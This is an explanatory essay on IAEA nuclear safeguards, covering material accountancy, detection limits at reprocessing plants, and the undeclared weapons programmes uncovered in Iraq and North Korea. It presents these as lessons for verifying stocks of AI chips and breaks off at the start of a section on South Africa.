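# Declared-Material Accountancy and Undeclared Facilities: Nuclear Safeguards and Their Lessons for AI Chips

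## How the IAEA checks declared nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes on civilian nuclear programmes to confirm that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The checks start from what each state declares, so inspectors have long faced the question of whether they can also find what it hides. The same question now applies to AI chips, because any agreement to limit computing power needs someone to count the chips, and a government could report one stock and keep another hidden.

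### What states agreed to

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members meet that definition: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members, including those five, to share the technology for it and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

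Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so that the agency can check the state's promise not to build nuclear weapons. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

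An agreement on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement because the state accepts safeguards on all source material (natural and depleted uranium, and thorium) and all special fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Older agreements covered only particular plants or consignments of material. After the NPT, according to an IAEA paper for its 1989 General Conference, the emphasis moved to the full fuel cycle, with verification "at certain strategic points". The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't cover mines and ore mills.

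### Keeping the books

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) likens material accountancy, the IAEA's main method, to a financial audit. The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the material it must place under safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement enters into force. The IAEA uses this report to build a national inventory. The state also supplies design information on each facility, covering its location, its purpose and how material moves through it.

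With that information, IAEA staff divide the facility into material balance areas. A material balance area may be a whole reactor or one section of a large plant, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary and take stock of everything inside. They also choose key measurement points, where the material is in a form that can be weighed or sampled, such as the tank where dissolved fuel enters a plant.

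From then on, the operator records every batch that enters or leaves, in grams of plutonium or uranium, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA monthly. The running total is called the book inventory. Periodically, usually once a year at large plants, the operator stops the process, cleans out the equipment as far as possible and measures the material that is there. This physical inventory takes about a week at a large plant.

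Inspectors then check the operator's work by comparing the state's reports with the plant's own records, counting items, watching the operator draw samples, taking duplicates for the IAEA to analyze, and testing the calibration of the instruments. They cannot measure every drum, so they choose drums at random. Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. An intact seal on a storage vessel is evidence that nobody has opened it, and a camera above a spent fuel pool records anything that leaves. Together with the inspections, these devices preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is, so inspectors don't have to measure the same material again at each visit. However, Kuperman and colleagues point out that a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals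 cannot cover large parts of it.

At the end of each period the accountants strike a balance:

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the stock expected from the records minus the stock the operator measures. Suppose an area begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should then hold 600 kg, so if the operator measures 594 kg, the MUF is 6 kg. The 6 kg may be stuck inside the pipes or lost in the waste, it may be a measurement error, or somebody may have taken it.

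How to interpret material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the form of the material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powders, liquids and gases. Inspectors can count items, so the MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or possibly diversion. With bulk material, they expect a nonzero MUF because every measurement carries some error. The MUF can also be negative, which means that inspectors measured more material than the plant's records show.

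Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's technical conclusion is a statement of the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) in each material balance area over a set period, with its limits of accuracy.

### How much and how soon

A few grams of material unaccounted for (MUF) would not cause alarm. INFCIRC/153 says safeguards aim for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities", where diversion means moving material from peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes. The IAEA had to put numbers on both "significant" and "timely".

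A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope.

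The deadlines are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The estimates in the IAEA glossary assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the matching detection goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn into weapon parts | Detection goal |
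|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal applies to an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes the whole amount at once. The IAEA allows a year to detect a gradual diversion, counted from when it starts. An outside panel that advises the IAEA's Director General also recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

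### Ten bombs' worth of error

Large reprocessing plants cannot meet these goals by accountancy alone. A plant like Rokkasho in Japan is designed to handle roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when a plant of that size closes its material balance. That is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the books could be off by enough plutonium for ten bombs even if the operator did everything right.

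The 80 kg is a standard deviation, written σ. If the errors follow a bell curve and no plutonium is missing, the MUF scatters around zero with that spread. To hold false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors must set the alarm threshold at 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. A real loss then has a 95 per cent chance of triggering the alarm only if it exceeds the threshold by at least another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29σ, which is 263 kg here, or about 33 significant quantities. A state that took exactly one significant quantity would face roughly a 6 per cent chance of an alarm, compared with 5 per cent if it took nothing.

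Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this case in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. He estimated that the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on a proposed nuclear trade agreement reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was concerned that 200 to 300 kg of plutonium a year could go unaccounted for under Japan's plans.

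The IAEA did not really dispute the calculation. It had acknowledged that it could not detect the loss of a single significant quantity at such plants, and instead used a looser "accountancy verification goal", set at what the instruments of the day could detect. By 1991 its criteria no longer included the term. Lyman notes that some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but suspects that it served to hide an embarrassing number.

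One solution, which Miller himself proposed, is to take inventory more often. With a weekly balance, only about 154 kg of plutonium passes through the plant between inventories. If the error is still 1 per cent, the smallest detectable loss falls to about 5 kg, which is below a significant quantity. But a plant that needs a week to take inventory cannot do so every week. Operators therefore have to estimate the plutonium while it is still moving through the process. This technique is called near-real-time accountancy, and its effectiveness depends on how accurate the estimates are.

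In 2001 BNFL, the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, and officials of Euratom, the European inspectorate, described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". In 2005 it emerged that a broken pipe had been leaking for months and that dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped from the vessels. The accounts showed the first sign of trouble, before the plant's safety instruments did, when safeguards staff noticed an unusual difference between shipped and received amounts. This was about eight months after the leak began, while the goal was to detect losses within one month.

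Plant operators say that a large amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) does not mean that anyone has stolen anything, and they are usually right. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator blamed powder clinging to the equipment and had built a system to measure it in place, but the system had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. Fifteen per cent of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the IAEA still could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. It asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. After a clean-out costing 100 million dollars, the operator announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. The innocent explanation was largely correct, but it took more than two years to establish. Inspectors in such cases cannot wait for proof without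 missing the detection deadline, even though an alarm raised sooner will probably be false.

The IAEA later also argued that inspectors could relax some checks at declared plants if they were satisfied that there were no hidden plants anywhere in the state, because stolen plutonium has to go somewhere for further processing. Kuperman and colleagues reply that this works only if the IAEA can find every clandestine facility in the country and the state cannot send the material to a second country for processing, and they doubt that either condition holds.

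The IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists 1 per cent as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing, so Miller's arithmetic still holds. The weakness is narrow, however. Kuperman and colleagues counted only five commercial reprocessing plants operating worldwide in 2012. At an ordinary power reactor, the plutonium is inside fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count.

### A hidden supply chain and a MUF of zero

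Better instruments would reduce the measurement error at Rokkasho, but they would not help inspectors detect weapons material that a state never sends through a declared plant.

A state with a single declared reactor might open the year with 400 fuel assemblies, receive 60, ship none and close with 460. Its MUF is then 400 + 60 − 0 − 460, which is zero. During the same year, the state might also mine and purify uranium and enrich it at an unreported plant. If the plant produces 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, the state has one significant quantity by December. Inspectors would still be correct to report a MUF of zero, because the calculation covers only declared material.

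Each of the four terms in the material balance equation describes material inside a material balance area or crossing the boundary of one. The equation therefore omits material that stays outside every such area, however precise the measurements. Inspectors also cannot trace material from the mine, because ore is not under accountancy. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list several routes by which a state might acquire a nuclear weapon, and identify diversion from declared sites as the only one that traditional safeguards were designed to detect.

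Accountancy still makes a hidden program harder for this state. A hidden enrichment plant that could draw on declared reactor fuel would start with much of the enrichment already done. Because inspectors watch that fuel, the state must either risk a shortfall in its accounts or build the entire supply chain for itself, starting with the mine. Lyman bases his case for better accountancy on this. He writes that even the IAEA's head of safeguards had conceded that the Agency could not be sure of discovering every undeclared activity, so it should make certain that no material leaks from the declared plants to the hidden ones.

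Safeguards specialists call a state's declaration correct if the material it lists is present in the amounts and places given, and complete if it lists everything the state was obliged to list. A state that accurately lists its other material but hides an enrichment plant has made a correct but incomplete declaration. The plant is an undeclared facility, meaning that the state had a duty to report it and did not.

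Accountancy tests correctness well, at least for things inspectors can count, but it does little to test completeness. The rules for checking a state's first report show why. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors verifying this initial report may go to any location where the report, or an inspection arising from it, indicates that there is nuclear material. They would therefore not visit a site that the state left out of the report and that no inspection pointed to.

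### Why inspectors stayed at declared sites

The IAEA's legal authority extended beyond what states declared. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the Agency both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". The paragraph does not use the word "declared". According to the IAEA glossary, the scope of a comprehensive agreement is not limited to the material a state has declared. The glossary has no legal status and dates from long after the events in question, but the plain wording of 1972 supports it on this point.

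The Agency may also make a special inspection if it considers the information it has from a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for it to do its job. A special inspection can give inspectors access to information and locations beyond those open to routine inspections. The state and the Agency must first consult, and the state must agree to the access. If it refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration or to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the Agency. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even before the dispute is settled. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

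The rules allowed an inspector who suspected a hidden plant to ask for access, but before 1991 inspectors kept to the sites on the list. The rules in the same document are part of the reason. During routine inspections, which made up most of the work, inspectors had access only to the agreed strategic points and the records. A special inspection needed a reason. Most of what the Agency knew about a state came from the state's own reports and from visits to declared plants, so if the records were in order, it had no grounds for asking to see anything else.

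States wrote those limits in deliberately. In 1967, during the negotiation of the NPT, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community opposed the clause that placed safeguards on non-nuclear-weapon states alone, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. These countries had nuclear industries to protect, and the IAEA text of 1972 reflects their kind of concern throughout. The Agency must avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets, and must keep routine inspections to the minimum needed to do the job. It normally gives between a day and a week of notice. The state may object to individual inspectors and may send its own officials to accompany the rest. It can also demand consultations if it feels the Agency is concentrating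 unduly on particular facilities.

A state that limits what inspectors can see may be protecting commercial secrets rather than hiding cheating. In 2004 Brazil, which had given up its pursuit of nuclear weapons, at first kept inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant by putting large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Kuperman and colleagues say Brazil did this to protect proprietary technology. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on access later that year.

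Cost and fairness also favored a focus on declared material. The IAEA wanted to treat all states alike, so it based its inspection effort on the type of plant and the amount of material. This put the heaviest burden on law-abiding countries with large civilian nuclear industries. Larrimore, an official who joined the safeguards department in 1985, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that those countries felt over-inspected and pressed the Agency to be more efficient. They had little reason to pay for searches for undeclared plants, since they had none.

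In an interview in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, published by the US government laboratory PNNL, a veteran of the Iraq inspections says that governments assumed a country that signed the NPT would keep its word. Inspectors were there to confirm that declared material stayed put, and nobody had asked them to find out whether the country was running a second programme. He objects to calling this the Agency's failure because, in his view, the international community as a whole understood the task that way. That seems fair about the limits on access, which states wrote, but a little too generous to the Agency about the rest. By his own account, published sources and intelligence contained signs of Iraq's interest in enrichment before 1991, and the IAEA could have used its existing powers to question Iraq. He thinks this would have exposed only part of the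 programme, and that inspectors needed wider rights to find the remainder. States began to grant those rights with the Additional Protocol of 1997.

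## Iraq: a weapons programme beside inspected sites

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors reported no significant diversion of its nuclear material. They knew of one Iraqi nuclear site, the Tuwaitha research centre just south of Baghdad. Iraq had declared four places there: the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 research reactor, the smaller French Tammuz-2 reactor, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a storage facility. Thorne (1992) estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these four places took up not much more than a quarter of the site. A former safeguards official interviewed in PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK* remembers Tuwaitha having hundreds of buildings.

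The reactor fuel was the declared material most useful for a weapon. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, lists 175 fuel elements holding 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. At the enrichment levels he gives, they contained about 33 kg of uranium-235 before use, more than the significant quantity of 25 kg.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear complex twice a year, in April and November. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection team after the war, says in PNNL's *First UNSCR 687 inspection in Iraq* that heavy escorts took the earlier inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high surrounded the complex and hid its newer part from visitors. Iraq had built them after Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a large French-supplied reactor at the site, in June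 1981. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi weapons physicist who later defected, says in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* that the escorts' routes avoided all the buildings used for secret research and that staff rehearsed their answers for days. According to the same source, an Iraqi physicist had served as an IAEA inspector, so the Iraqi government knew the procedures well.

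The inspection timetable also allowed Iraq to use even the inspected buildings for something else between April and November, as the inspector Jacques Baute points out in the PNNL interview.

The last inspection before the war took place in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. On 27 November the IAEA announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards, and nothing discovered since has contradicted this. Hansard (1990) records a British minister reporting the result to Parliament.

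### What Iraq left out

In late 1981, Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the effort, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack on Osirak. Over the next decade, his scientists and others tried five methods: electromagnetic separation, gas centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and lasers. The largest share of the money and staff went to electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned.

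| Site | Purpose | State in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad | Electromagnetic enrichment | Buildings almost finished, part of the equipment installed and under test |
| Ash Sharqat, further north | A second plant of the same kind | Under construction, with no separation equipment |
| Al Jesira, near Mosul | Preparing uranium for enrichment | Producing |
| Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad | Developing centrifuges | One advanced machine tested |
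| Al Atheer | Developing and making weapons | Under construction |
| Al Qa Qaa | Explosive parts of the weapon | Work under way inside a conventional explosives factory |
| Undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha | Research on most of the above | In use |

These were only the main sites. By January 1992 Thorne had listed 19 sites involved in mining, enrichment or weapons work, but the list still did not include Rashdiya.

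Estimates of the programme's size vary. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Garry Dillon and Baute put the cost at "certainly in excess of three billion dollars". The Middle East Policy Council reports an early estimate of $5 billion and a later one of $10 billion. I trust Dillon and Baute's figure most, because each of them led the IAEA's Iraq team and they had the programme's own documents to work from, but they offer it only as a minimum. David Kay, the chief inspector on several of the 1991 missions, told the US Senate that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had taken part, although Albright thinks only a few hundred people really mattered.

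Despite that spending, Iraq had made very little weapons material by January 1991. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), a report to the Security Council, found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams. Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule. Dillon and Baute calculate that the two electromagnetic plants together would have yielded about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. Albright, who also counts centrifuges, estimates that Iraq would have had enough for its first bomb by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century.

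At one point the hidden programme used a declared facility. Iraqi staff made fuel from natural uranium, irradiated it in the IRT-5000 reactor and separated 2.7 g of plutonium from it, in breach of the safeguards agreement. They got another 2.26 g from a spent fuel element that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. The total, about 5 g, is 1/1,600 of a significant quantity and too little for a weapon. But undeclared uranium had gone into an inspected reactor and come out again without the inspectors noticing. They had counted the declared fuel correctly, but could not tell from that count what else had been in the reactor.

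### Clues before the war

Electromagnetic separation needs huge magnets, large halls and a great deal of electricity. According to the Middle East Policy Council, intelligence agencies had therefore assumed that they would spot such a plant early, and they also doubted that anyone would bother with a method from the 1940s. Kay describes how Iraq built Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat to the same plans but made them look different, hid the power and water lines, and left Tarmiya with little visible security. The United States had unwittingly helped by giving Iraq satellite intelligence during the Iran-Iraq War, which showed the Iraqis what American satellites could see. Satellites could photograph the buildings at Tarmiya, but apparently nobody recognized their purpose.

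Purchasing records would not have revealed much about Tarmiya either. Albright notes that no export control list covered the main equipment and that Iraq could make prototypes domestically. A Yugoslav firm won the contract to build the plant in 1987, so some foreigners had been on the site. But Baute believes that hardly anyone outside a core group in Iraq knew what the plant was for.

For centrifuges, however, Iraq had to buy special steel, carbon fibre and German expertise abroad. Western governments discovered in 1989 that it was trying to buy centrifuges, according to *Controlling the Bomb* (1993), an American policy paper. In March 1990 a US Customs sting led to the arrest of five people in London for trying to get bomb triggers for Iraq. Dillon and Baute reviewed press reports from the late 1980s and concluded that the coverage should have aroused suspicion. They presume that intelligence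 agencies knew more, and complain that holders of such information guard it even when they are badly placed to use it.

The clues outsiders had were mostly about centrifuges, which were still years from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb. These clues probably would not have led anyone to Tarmiya, the plant closest to completion.

### Three declarations and a convoy

Security Council Resolution 687, the ceasefire resolution of 3 April 1991, gave Iraq 15 days to declare everything it had related to nuclear weapons. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing. This was plainly untrue, since the IAEA had been counting Iraq's highly enriched fuel for years. The Agency then asked again. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's second declaration, of 27 April, covered the material already under safeguards,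 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. It omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Jesira, Rashdiya, Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa.

The first inspection team, 35 people under Perricos, arrived in mid-May. Bombs had hit every important building at Tuwaitha. In one area, somebody had wrecked the buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Neither fitted that description, so the team took photographs. In Vienna, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, looked at the photographs and told Perricos that the layout matched the enrichment plant he knew at Oak Ridge.

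Reconnaissance photographs showed that as soon as the first inspection team left, the Iraqis had dug up large discs, which were magnets for electromagnetic separation, from a spot outside Tuwaitha. In June a second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by the time they got in the equipment had gone. Three days later the team arrived unannounced at another camp, near Falluja. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the convoy.

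In a third declaration, on 7 July, Iraq admitted to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment, to the plutonium work, and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had imported some of the uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted some from its own phosphate ores. It still denied any plan to build a weapon.

Inspectors could also check such statements by wiping surfaces in buildings and having the dust analyzed in a laboratory for tiny particles of nuclear material. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) counts this among the techniques that exposed the programme, and says it has since become one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

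Inspectors found proof of the weapons work in Iraqi documents. In September 1991, acting on information from member states, the sixth inspection team entered a building in central Baghdad and found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the reports, removed those on weapon design, and returned the rest about six hours later. However, some inspectors had hidden documents in their clothing, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the weapons plant. The next day, at the programme's headquarters, the team refused to hand over more documents it had found, and the Iraqis held the inspectors in the car park until 28 September while television crews filmed.

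The remaining large gaps closed only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it invited the inspectors back at once and led them to a cache of documents at his family's chicken farm, claiming that Kamel had hidden them without the government's knowledge. Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages, by Albright's count, and admitted that the centrifuge work had been at Rashdiya. Kamel himself told the IAEA little about nuclear matters that it had not just heard in Baghdad.

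### "Dream conditions"

Under Resolution 687, inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq at any time without notice, interview anyone, demand any document and use any technology they thought useful. They also had orders to destroy, remove or disable what they found. Baute calls these "dream conditions for verification" and doubts a state would ever accept them in an ordinary treaty. Iraq accepted them because it had lost a war. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, made the same point at a panel that Kreger (2014) describes in *IAEA Iraq Inspections*.

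The work took far longer than planned. The Security Council had allowed 15 days for the declaration and 45 for a destruction plan. In PNNL's *Implementing Verification under UNSCR 687*, Baute remarks that 15 years would have been closer than 15 days. In 1994 Iraqi officials denied for four days that they had ever worked on laser enrichment, and admitted it only because a member state had tipped off the inspectors. Inspectors suspected that the centrifuge headquarters was at Rashdiya, on the outskirts of Baghdad. The resolution gave them the right to enter any building in the country, but they could not settle the matter until Iraq confirmed it more than four years later.

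Unlimited access was less decisive than the phrase "anytime, anywhere" suggests, because it worked best when inspectors already had a photograph or a tip to act on, as at Falluja. It also made intelligence more useful, because a team could reach a suspect building before the Iraqis had emptied it.

### The plan to seize the reactor fuel

A crash programme to build a bomb from the declared fuel at Tuwaitha was among the secrets that came out in August 1995, and the IAEA (1995) reported it to the Security Council that December. In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership had ordered its scientists to take the fuel, extract the highly enriched uranium and make a weapon, which Kamel wanted within six months.

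The fuel was still in place when inspectors counted it in November. According to the Middle East Policy Council, Iraq intended to start the diversion after that visit. By mid-January technicians had installed the recovery equipment at Tuwaitha and cut the ends off one fresh fuel element. The bombing that began on 17 January 1991 destroyed the building, and they never extracted any uranium.

The Iraqis planned to process one fuel element a day starting in mid-January, so they would have used roughly 75 to 100 of the 175 elements by the next regular inspection in April. Inspectors count fuel elements one by one, so the loss would have been obvious. That would have been too late if the scientists had met Kamel's deadline at the end of February. But IAEA experts later concluded that they could not have met it, and several inspectors thought the bomb would most likely have been ready between the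 middle and the end of 1991. On that estimate, inspectors would have discovered the diversion before the bomb was ready, unless Iraq had refused them entry, which would itself have raised suspicion.

The margin was thin and depended on Iraqi delays. The IAEA's detection goal for such material was one month, but it visited only every six months. In the Agency's defence, the fresh and lightly used fuel, which was the easiest to process, held only about 22 kg of uranium-235, just short of a significant quantity.

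Inspections clearly meant that Iraq could take the fuel only once, in a hurry, between two visits. The evidence that safeguards had protected the fuel for a decade is weaker. Iraq denies that it considered taking the fuel before August 1990, but Albright suspects that the option was there from the start. Either way, the fuel would have yielded one bomb, or two with difficulty, so a government that wanted an arsenal needed its own production with or without inspections.

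After the war, inspectors found the declared fuel intact. During the bombing, the Iraqis had moved the used fuel to a farm outside Tuwaitha and put it in pits. Perricos says satellites missed this completely. Thorne recalls that the Iraqis readily showed the team the place, while Perricos remembers having to press them. The IAEA accounted for all the safeguarded fuel and had removed it from Iraq by February 1994.

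### Who or what failed

The discovery "severely shook public confidence" in safeguards, according to *Lessons from post-war Iraq for the international full-scope safeguards regime*, an article in *Arms Control Today*. Iraq had broken its agreement, and by September 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors had found it in non-compliance. People have disagreed ever since about whether the Agency had also failed.

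*Controlling the Bomb* blames the IAEA's timidity, arguing that it ordered no special inspections in Iraq because it was afraid of damaging the consensus among its member states. Dillon and Baute also call Iraq a failure of safeguards, but they say the IAEA's staff had carried out the system as designed. They call it "a failure made inevitable by a fundamental weakness of the system itself", since states had never equipped the IAEA to deal with undeclared material.

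Much of the disagreement comes from judging correctness and completeness together. The material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha was still there, and the 5 g of plutonium is a tiny exception. A British minister separated the two questions when he told Parliament that inspections had shown no significant diversion but that Iraq had still circumvented safeguards (Hansard, 1991). Iraq had promised to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, and judged by that promise they failed badly, because it had hidden hundreds of tonnes of uranium and an entire weapons programme.

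The charge of timidity is harder to judge. The Agency had little basis for a special inspection, because governments held most of the useful information and did not share it. Once they began sharing it, in the weeks between the first and second inspections of 1991, the inspectors caught the convoy within days of starting work. This suggests that a lack of information had held them back more than timidity had. The evidence is imperfect, however, because the war had also given the inspectors new powers, and some of the best intelligence came from watching the Iraqis hide equipment from them.

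The Agency's defence is weakest at Tuwaitha. Every part of the weapons programme began there, on a site that inspectors visited twice a year. They knew without any intelligence reports that most of the site lay outside their inspections, and the press had speculated for years about what Iraq might be doing in secret. Baute argues that the wider access rights of the later Additional Protocol would have stopped Iraq from doing most of this work at Tuwaitha. Even without those rights, the Agency could have asked to see the other buildings before the war and reported any refusal to its Board.

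## North Korea and the drafting of the Additional Protocol, 1992 to 1997

While inspectors were still digging up equipment in Iraq, the IAEA had to judge another doubtful declaration, from North Korea, this time without the powers of a ceasefire resolution. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985. The treaty gives a new member 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years, until April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared less than 100 grams of separated plutonium, about a hundredth of a significant quantity. It said the plutonium all came from one separation run in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

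This modest job had supposedly been done in a plant that the North Koreans called a laboratory. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, Perricos, who took charge of the North Korean inspections after leaving the Iraq team, remembers it as bigger than a standard reprocessing plant.

### Plutonium in the dust

Inspectors asked to take dust samples, or swipes, inside the plant, as the IAEA had just learned to do in Iraq. The IAEA's Board had not yet approved the technique for ordinary safeguards, so North Korea could have refused. It agreed, apparently because its officials did not know how much chemists could learn from the dust.

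The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. When a plant dissolves a batch of fuel, most of the plutonium goes into the product and a little into the waste, so the two should have the same mix. In the results from North Korea, the product and waste did not match, and Blix compared them to two gloves that did not make a pair. Richard Hooper, an IAEA statistician, adds that particles from the area where the plant finished its plutonium had a mix unlike anything North Korea had declared. This suggested that there was more plutonium somewhere.

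The particles also pointed to three separations, though North Korea had declared only one. Chemists can date a separation because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of the remaining plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. Particles from a single separation should therefore all give the same date.

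Measurements at a declared plant had thus shown that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, which inspectors could not have learned from the accounts alone. But the measurements could not show where the missing plutonium was. They also could not show how much was missing, because a particle from a 10-gram batch can look exactly like one from a 10-kilogram batch. The best remaining evidence of the amount was the waste, whose volume and contents would indicate how much fuel the plant had dissolved.

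In North Korea, the inspectors needed satellite images, which only intelligence agencies could supply at the time. The images showed a site at Yongbyon that resembled a waste store in Iraq. Perricos says the likeness was easy to recognize because the Soviet Union had supplied both countries. Later images showed that the site had been covered with earth and planted with grass and trees.

In February 1993, after long meetings had failed to settle the matter, Blix asked for a special inspection of two sites the Agency suspected of holding the waste. The IAEA had never demanded one against a state's wishes. North Korea replied that these were military sites with no nuclear purpose. Blix took the dispute to the Board, whose members looked through the images in sequence and backed him. In March, North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT.

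According to Hooper, that Board meeting mattered because it changed the Board's attitude to intelligence, though people remember it for the special inspection. The Agency already had the authority to request one and wanted only political support. The Board had always held that the Agency should not use information that only some states could provide. It had made an exception for Iraq because it considered the work there to be disarmament under a Security Council resolution, not safeguards. The North Korean case fell under an ordinary safeguards agreement, so once the Board had accepted satellite images there, the Agency could use information from governments as a routine part of its work.

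The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, but the inspectors were still not allowed to carry out their inspection. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that would have shown how long the fuel had been inside. This destroyed the other good record of past production. That October, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA supervision as part of the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States that put off the question of the waste sites until much later.

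The special inspection mechanism therefore raised the alarm but did not uncover anything. The sampling had also benefited from surprise. A government that knows what a swipe sample can reveal may scrub its buildings, replace the floors or keep inspectors out of the relevant rooms.

### Fifteen years of records in South Africa

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium to the IAEA. That autumn the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its members, wanted assurance that the declaration was complete. Inspectors could easily weigh the uranium in the vault, but they also had to work out whether there had once been more.

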